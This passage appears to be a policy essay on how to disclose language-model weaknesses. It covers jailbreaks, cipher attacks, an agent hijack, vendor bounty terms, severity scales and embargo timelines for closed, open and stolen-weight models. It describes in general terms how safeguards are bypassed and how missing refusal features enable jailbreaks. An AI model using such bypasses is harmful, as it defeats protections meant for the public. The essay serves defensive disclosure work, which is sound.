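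Secrecy probably hurts small companies and academics more than the attackers it is meant to stop. States and the largest AI companies can rediscover many results, but a small company that adapts an open-weight model, or an academic who might have found an easy fix, may never hear about a weakness. But secrecy does keep results from moderately skilled criminals. Whether that benefit outweighs the harm depends on the kind of result. Methods and findings about how safeguards work are very useful to small defenders, so there is a good case for publishing them. Software that completes an attack is less useful to them, and those who need it for testing can often get it privately.

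A company that decides which findings are too dangerous to release can also hold back findings that would embarrass it. Outsiders already struggle to check claims about closed models because they can't inspect the weights. If they also agree to withhold what they find in open models, customers and governments will have to rely even more on what developers choose to tell them.

Barez and colleagues suggest that developers test their systems before release against adversaries who know exactly how the safeguards work. A safeguard that passes such a test loses little when someone publishes how it works. One that fails may still be useful for a while, but it gives the developer a reason to discourage researchers from publishing its details.

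## How a discovered model weakness should be disclosed

A researcher who delays publishing a weakness still has to tell someone who can fix it. Software engineers do this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first reports the flaw to those who can repair it, then tells the public after an agreed time. AI developers have adopted parts of this practice, but trained models differ from programs in ways that affect whom to tell and how long to wait.

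### The routine in software

A researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company, with enough detail to reproduce it. The company confirms the flaw, then writes and distributes a patch. Both sides keep the flaw secret until the patch is out, under an embargo that usually has a time limit. The researcher then publishes the details and gets the credit, and customers learn why they should update. If the company has done nothing by the deadline, the researcher can publish anyway, which gives the company a reason to hurry.

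Some flaws affect several companies' products at once. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes how CERT/CC, an American coordination centre, has handled such cases since 1988. The centre receives the report, arranges fixes with every affected company and publishes an advisory once the fixes are out, so no single company can suppress the finding. Embargoes on publication traditionally lasted a few months.

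OpenAI borrowed the idea in 2019, when it held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake text. It called the staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure", an older name for the same practice. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* recounts that two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version to show that a malicious group could do the same. One of them objected that disclosure delays in software often last only about a month, while OpenAI's lasted several. But a month is often long enough to patch software, whereas no patch could make readers immune to fake text, so OpenAI's delay had no natural end.

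### What is different about a model

Developers can seldom fully fix a gap in a model's refusals. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released, to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and placed export controls on the model on June 12. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

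According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did. Software patches rarely have this kind of side effect. The 99% figure applies only to the reported technique, and a variation on it might get past the classifier more often.

It can also be unclear whether a model has a flaw. Anthropic maintained that the technique had unlocked only routine defensive work, which its filters blocked out of caution, and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. The government had considered the same report serious enough to restrict the model. Anthropic has an interest in its interpretation, and the two sides had no agreed standard for settling the matter. Disputes over a software bug can usually be settled by running the researcher's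 code to see whether it works.

Disclosure is also harder when one weakness affects several developers. Strong jailbreaks often work on models from different pretraining runs, and *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal jailbreaks (those that work across many kinds of harmful request) coordination problems rather than one company's bugs. Telling only one developer leaves the others exposed, but telling more people makes a leak more likely. If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the report during the embargo, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five recipients and 26% with 30.

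Nobody can recall an open-weight model's weights once others have copied them, so an embargo that lasted until every copy was safe would never end. A software embargo can end when most customers have had a chance to update.

### Does finding flaws help at all?

Coordinated disclosure assumes that finding flaws makes people safer. Eric Rescorla, a computer security researcher, questioned this in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005). Fixing a flaw helps if attackers would otherwise have found the same one, or if the number of remaining flaws falls enough that attackers struggle to find any. If neither is true, finding and fixing flaws achieves little, and each announcement endangers customers who haven't updated. Rescorla saw little sign that the number was falling, because his data on published vulnerabilities couldn't rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at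 a constant rate for years.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, later examined about 200 exploits from a private collection and estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. At that rate, the chance that someone else discloses a given flaw during a three-month embargo is about 1.5% (1 − 0.943^0.25).

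Attackers can often find software flaws without help, but RAND's figure suggests that they rarely find the same flaw as a defender within a short time. An embargo therefore looks quite safe, but looking for flaws also seems less worthwhile, since fixing them helps mainly by reducing the number left to find. The true rate of rediscovery may be higher, because an attacker who finds a flaw has no reason to announce it.

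There seems to be no comparable estimate for language models. Rediscovery is probably more common for jailbreaks found by combining known tricks, since anyone who combines the same tricks will presumably find some of the same jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models using simple public techniques. A weakness that shows up only in the activations of a private model should be much harder to rediscover, unless the weights leak.

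Developers could help measure how often reported techniques are already in use. Anthropic, for example, keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to research and mitigate jailbreaks. When a researcher reports a technique, the company could search those records for earlier uses of it. The share of reported techniques with earlier uses would help researchers judge how long they can safely wait.

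How much disclosure helps when a model has hundreds of jailbreaks depends largely on how many each fix removes. Suppose a model has 200 universal jailbreaks and the developer receives ten reports. If each fix removes one jailbreak, 190 remain and attackers are barely affected. If each removes a separate family of 15, only 50 remain, and an attacker searching at random needs about four times as long to find one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. A report that explains what happens inside the model might help a developer do this, though that is more a hope than a finding.

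### What the reporting channels accept

In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems in their policies. Among companies that build the underlying models, only 8% had no channel, and about half mentioned AI.

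The policies that address AI accepted reports of jailbreaks 27% of the time and reports of model extraction, in which someone copies a model or steals information about it, about 90% of the time.

Researchers also need a safe harbor, which is a company's promise not to take them to court for testing its product. Piao and colleagues found one in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others. Overall, roughly one in five companies had one. Even a safe harbor may not protect someone who reports a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that looking for harmful outputs breaks the developers' terms of use, and the promise may not apply if the policy excludes jailbreaks.

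This picture of the largest developers comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 review. Both have a personal stake, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

| Channel | What it accepts | What the researcher may reveal later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic weapons bounties | Jailbreaks about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, from approved participants | Nothing without the company's consent |
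| Anthropic's Fable 5 cyber programme | Cyber jailbreaks from anyone, unpaid | The finding, after agreeing on the timing |
| Google's in-product feedback | Complaints about particular replies | No agreement to sign, but no promise of a response |
| SpaceXAI's safety email address | Model problems that its bounty excludes | No agreement to sign, but no promise of a response |

Meta also excludes jailbreaks from its programme. Google has said that disclosure programmes are the wrong approach to such problems because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this. Even if Google is right that fixes take a long time, that is a reason for a longer embargo, and the company still needs to hear about the weakness before it can start fixing it.

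The confidentiality terms are a serious problem when several models share a weakness. Someone who submits a jailbreak to a bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks may lose the right to warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Anthropic's cyber programme explicitly allows researchers to tell other affected companies, so a developer can evidently accept reports without that restriction.

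As Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them, these channels are all set up to receive jailbreaks, which count because of the harmful output they produce, rather than findings about a model's internals. A draft severity scale from Anthropic has the same limit. It scores a cyber jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily others could obtain it. If the first score is zero, the finding is classed as informational and the scoring stops.

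Suppose a researcher shows that a model's refusal features don't activate for a whole family of cyberattack requests, but hasn't yet gotten a useful answer from the model. The scale would presumably rate this finding as informational, even if it could lead to many jailbreaks. Researchers who report a finding about internals would therefore benefit from including at least one working example.

The scale also gives a technique no points for being easy to obtain if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. A company can reasonably deal first with jailbreaks that are already online, but the discreet researcher may then wait longest for a fix. That is a good reason to agree on a deadline at the start. Anthropic says the final rating can rise if no quick fix exists.

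British officials have also tried to adapt software practice. According to Professional Security, *From bugs to bypasses*, which the AI Security Institute produced with the National Cyber Security Centre, builds on the Centre's guidance on software flaws and suggests principles for programmes that accept or reward reports of ways around a model's safeguards. These programmes, too, are about bypasses, so a finding about a model's internals fits them only if it leads to one.

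*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) makes the broadest proposal, calling for a standard report form, legal protection for researchers and a way to send each report to every affected company. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released an early version of a similar system, FLARE-AI, which sends reports about AI models into CERT/CC's process. It depends on developers choosing to take part.

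The law mostly covers incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and a California law in force since January 2026 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Under the California law, stealing a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Neither law seems to require a company to respond to a researcher who reports a weakness that nobody has exploited yet.

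### What happened when researchers reported

The recorded cases vary enormously in how quickly the developer responded.

| Report | Time | Response |
|---|---|---|
| A US government agency to OpenAI, about two flaws in ChatGPT Agent | One business day | Fixes deployed |
| Amazon researchers' report on Fable 5 | 19 days from suspension to restored access | New classifier |
| Academic report to OpenAI and Anthropic about jailbreaks written in cipher | Four to five months from first report to publication | OpenAI engaged within days; Anthropic gave no meaningful feedback |
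| Barton-Cooper to SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak | About ten months to his public account | Automated reply only |

The problems that were fixed fastest were partly ordinary software flaws. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, combined these flaws with a trick that hijacked the AI agent, and that it took control in about half of its attempts. OpenAI could presumably fix the software without changing the model's behavior.

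*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a less direct route. The researchers sent a report to Anthropic's user-safety address in April and again in May. They then emailed individual Anthropic researchers at addresses found in published papers, and one replied and promised to pass the details on. Anthropic has since opened its cyber programme, but it would not cover a cipher jailbreak involving another kind of harm. The paper calls such findings "inherently complex to fix".

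Government testers and large companies seem to get more attention than academics, although they may also report more serious problems. The UK's AI Security Institute found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, which led OpenAI to change the product, how it enforces its policies and how it trains its classifiers. The Institute had unusually deep access, including to versions of the models that don't refuse requests and to a safety monitor's written reasoning. In an older case that Piao and colleagues cite, a team reported that invisible changes to text could fool several commercial language systems. The team got little response, and most of the companies had not fixed the problem at the time.

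*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) is a useful example of how to disclose a weakness. Its public version has cleaned-up prompts and leaves out the high-risk details. Reviewers and the affected companies can get the full transcripts, and the companies can also use them to check that the weakness hasn't returned in a later model. Since the next model may well have some of the same weaknesses, that check could matter as much as the original fix.

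None of these reports seems to have begun with a finding about a language model's internals. The closest precedent is the attack on Gmail's file-recognition model, where Google adopted the defence that worked.

### Criteria for deciding what to release

MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, set out disclosure criteria in October 2026. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) say that anyone releasing results should consider the weakness's severity, transferability, scalability, patchability and downstream consequences. They don't say how to weigh these criteria. They don't define them either, but the meanings are fairly clear. Scalability, for example, is how easily someone can use the weakness repeatedly.

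The criteria were written for a benchmark that compares eight open-weight models, and its tests exclude attacks that need access to internal states. The criteria still work for a finding about internals because they concern what people can do with it, regardless of how the researcher found it.

When deciding what MLCommons should release, Maple and colleagues treated each release as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. They also considered whether a lack of information is what holds attackers back. It often is for weapons of mass destruction, so they published only the average result across all eight models for that category.

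They also decided not to publish a model's results for any single category until they could give margins of error. On replies to jailbreaks, their automated judge flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and passed 16.4% of unsafe ones. Someone reporting a single weakness should take similar care, because a developer that responds to a false alarm by changing its model may make the model worse for ordinary users.

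### Three cases

Suppose a researcher studying a model's activations finds that the model doesn't recognise the harm in a certain family of requests for help attacking power stations. The researcher writes 100 such requests, and the model complies with nearly all of them. The severity is high whatever the model, but the other criteria depend on who has the weights.

| | One closed model | Open model with a closed sibling | Closed model with stolen weights |
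|---|---|---|---|
| Transferability | Unknown until someone tests other models | High if the two share a pretraining run | Complete for the stolen version, and perhaps high for the next |
| Scalability | Limited by monitoring and bans | Unlimited on downloaded copies | Unlimited for the few who have a copy |
| Patchability | Good | Good for the sibling, none for downloaded copies | Good for the deployed system, none for the stolen copy |
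| Downstream consequences | Small once a fix works | Last as long as people use the open model | Last as long as the stolen copy is useful |

#### One closed model

The researcher should immediately tell the developer and, because the requests concern critical infrastructure, a government testing institute. The report should explain which requests work and which features do not activate, so that the developer can try to fix the weakness for all similar requests.

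The researcher should also withhold some of the requests from the developer. MLCommons protects its test prompts because a developer could otherwise train on them without making the model safer. Suppose the researcher sends 70 requests and keeps 30. If the repaired model refuses 68 of the 70 but only 15 of the 30, the developer has mostly taught it to recognise the examples. The researcher can then send the remaining 30 and ask the developer to try again.

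Ninety days seems a reasonable deadline, with a shorter one for an acknowledgement. If nobody answers within two weeks, the researcher can go through CERT/CC. The researcher should also try a few of the requests on other companies' models, and warn those companies before signing any agreement that would forbid the warning.

Once the fix holds up, the researcher can publish the kind of failure and the explanation, but leave out the requests that trigger it. If the developer misses the deadline, publishing the full details, as software researchers sometimes do, would give attackers a working method. It would be better to announce only that the model has a serious weakness and how long the developer has known, which is roughly what Barton-Cooper did with SpaceXAI. Customers and regulators can then pressure the developer without knowing the method.

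This timetable assumes that an outsider found the weakness. Most people who can read a closed model's activations work for its developer, and nobody sets them a deadline for disclosure. Anthropic has promised to notify the US government when it identifies significant jailbreaks, and several leading developers have agreed to share such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the developers to publish how much they use the agreement.

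#### An open model and its closed sibling

Whoever finds the weakness should again tell the developer first, and the developer should first protect the related closed model. The embargo should last only as long as it takes to protect the systems that someone can still change.

Those systems include the services of other companies that run the open model. The developer could send the largest of these companies a classifier that catches the requests, without explaining the weakness. This reduces the damage from a leak, although a skilled recipient could work out part of the weakness by testing what the classifier blocks. Two or three weeks might be enough for this stage, since adding a filter is quicker than retraining.

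Smaller companies will hear about the weakness only when the researcher publishes, and no one else can protect their services for them. That is a strong reason to publish the explanation within the usual 90 days, along with the classifier if possible. Publishing gives little extra help to people who want to misuse a downloaded copy of the model, because they can already fine-tune its refusals away. The exact requests that exploit the weakness should stay private, because they may still work on other companies' models.

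#### A model whose weights are known to be stolen

The researcher should tell only the developer and the government, on the same day. Whoever stole the model can run the same analysis on their copy, so the chance of rediscovery is much higher than usual. If they have a 50% chance of finding the weakness within a year, they have about a 16% chance of finding it within three months, compared with 1.5% at the rediscovery rate RAND estimated for software.

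The developer should add a filter within days instead of waiting for the next round of training, because the thieves can't test attacks in private against a filter they don't have. It should also search its records for requests like the researcher's, in case someone has already used the weakness.

Other developers and the public have good reason to learn about the theft, and it can be announced before the weakness is disclosed and without mentioning it. The developer can't fix the stolen copy, so publishing the details of the weakness never becomes safe. The researcher can eventually publish a general lesson, such as a way to check other models for silent refusal features, but should leave out which requests this model fails to recognise. Keeping those requests secret may at least slow down less skilled people who buy the copy from the thieves.

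Permanent secrecy would let the developer claim a fix that nobody else can check. A government institute or an independent auditor could hold the evidence, test the fix, and review each year whether the details still need protection. If the stolen weights appear online in the meantime, other companies may run the model, so the researcher should then follow the disclosure timetable for an open-weight model.
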